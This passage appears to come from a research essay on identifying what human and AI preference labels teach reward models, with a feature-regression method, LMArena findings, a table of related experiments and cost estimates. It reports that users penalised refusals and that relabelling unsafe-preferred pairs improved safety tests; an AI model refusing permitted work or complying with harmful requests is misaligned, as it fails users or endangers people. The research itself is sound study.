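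2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that do not match the feature.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, while holding length constant.

The first two steps don't use the labels. They show which preferences a dataset can measure, since labellers cannot express a preference between formal and informal answers if every answer is formal. The third step shows what the labellers preferred.

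In LMArena, a public site where users vote on responses, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In Anthropic's early preference data, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels where users had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the changed data picked the right response in 46.2% of safety tests, up from 8.9%, and showed no clear loss elsewhere.

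To compare human and AI labels on the same pairs, researchers could run the first two steps once and the third step separately for each source. Suppose advice to check local rules raises a response's win rate by 10 points in the human labels and lowers it by 5 in the AI labels. Developers could examine this 15-point disagreement, then replace the AI labels with human ones only on pairs that contain such advice, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

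The method captures only part of what labellers respond to. Its features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting labellers' choices. The features were still more informative than the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis and colleagues), which yielded fewer than two-thirds as many statistically significant preferences. Features can also mislead about why labellers prefer a response. In the Community Alignment data, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts.

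Rare values are especially easy to miss, since a distinction that appears in few pairs may not get one of the 32 features. When Movva and colleagues compared preferences across datasets, they left out features found in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs. Researchers interested in rare distinctions should name them in advance and have people mark which response in each pair shows each one more strongly.

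### Which tests researchers have run

Published experiments cover several parts of this design:

| Test | Closest experiment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, AI labels, both and neither | Lee and colleagues, on summaries | Both labels on the same pairs, and results for rare values |
| Different shares of human labels | Frankel and colleagues | New human judgements |
| Removing human labels from a mixture | *SAIL*, on images | Text, and an independent labelling model |
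| Uninformative labels | Frankel and colleagues, with a random scorer | Shuffled human labels |
| Invented norm | Wen and colleagues, on poems | Several norms, and versions with the rule reversed |
| Judge bias towards related models | Awuni and colleagues | Closed models |
| Naming what labels teach | Movva and colleagues | Human and AI labels on the same pairs |

Xia and colleagues also compared pooled, corrected and fully true labels, but they simulated the AI labels in their main experiments. None of these experiments combines the four arms with rare pairs chosen in advance. A company may have run such a test privately, or a less prominent paper may report one.

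The invented-norm test is the cheapest way to start. Twenty norms with 30 test pairs each make 600 pairs, and no panel is needed because the written rules determine the correct answers. The full factorial needs only about 20,100 human labels because its arms can share them. At $1 each, the labels would cost about $20,000, not counting training and evaluation.
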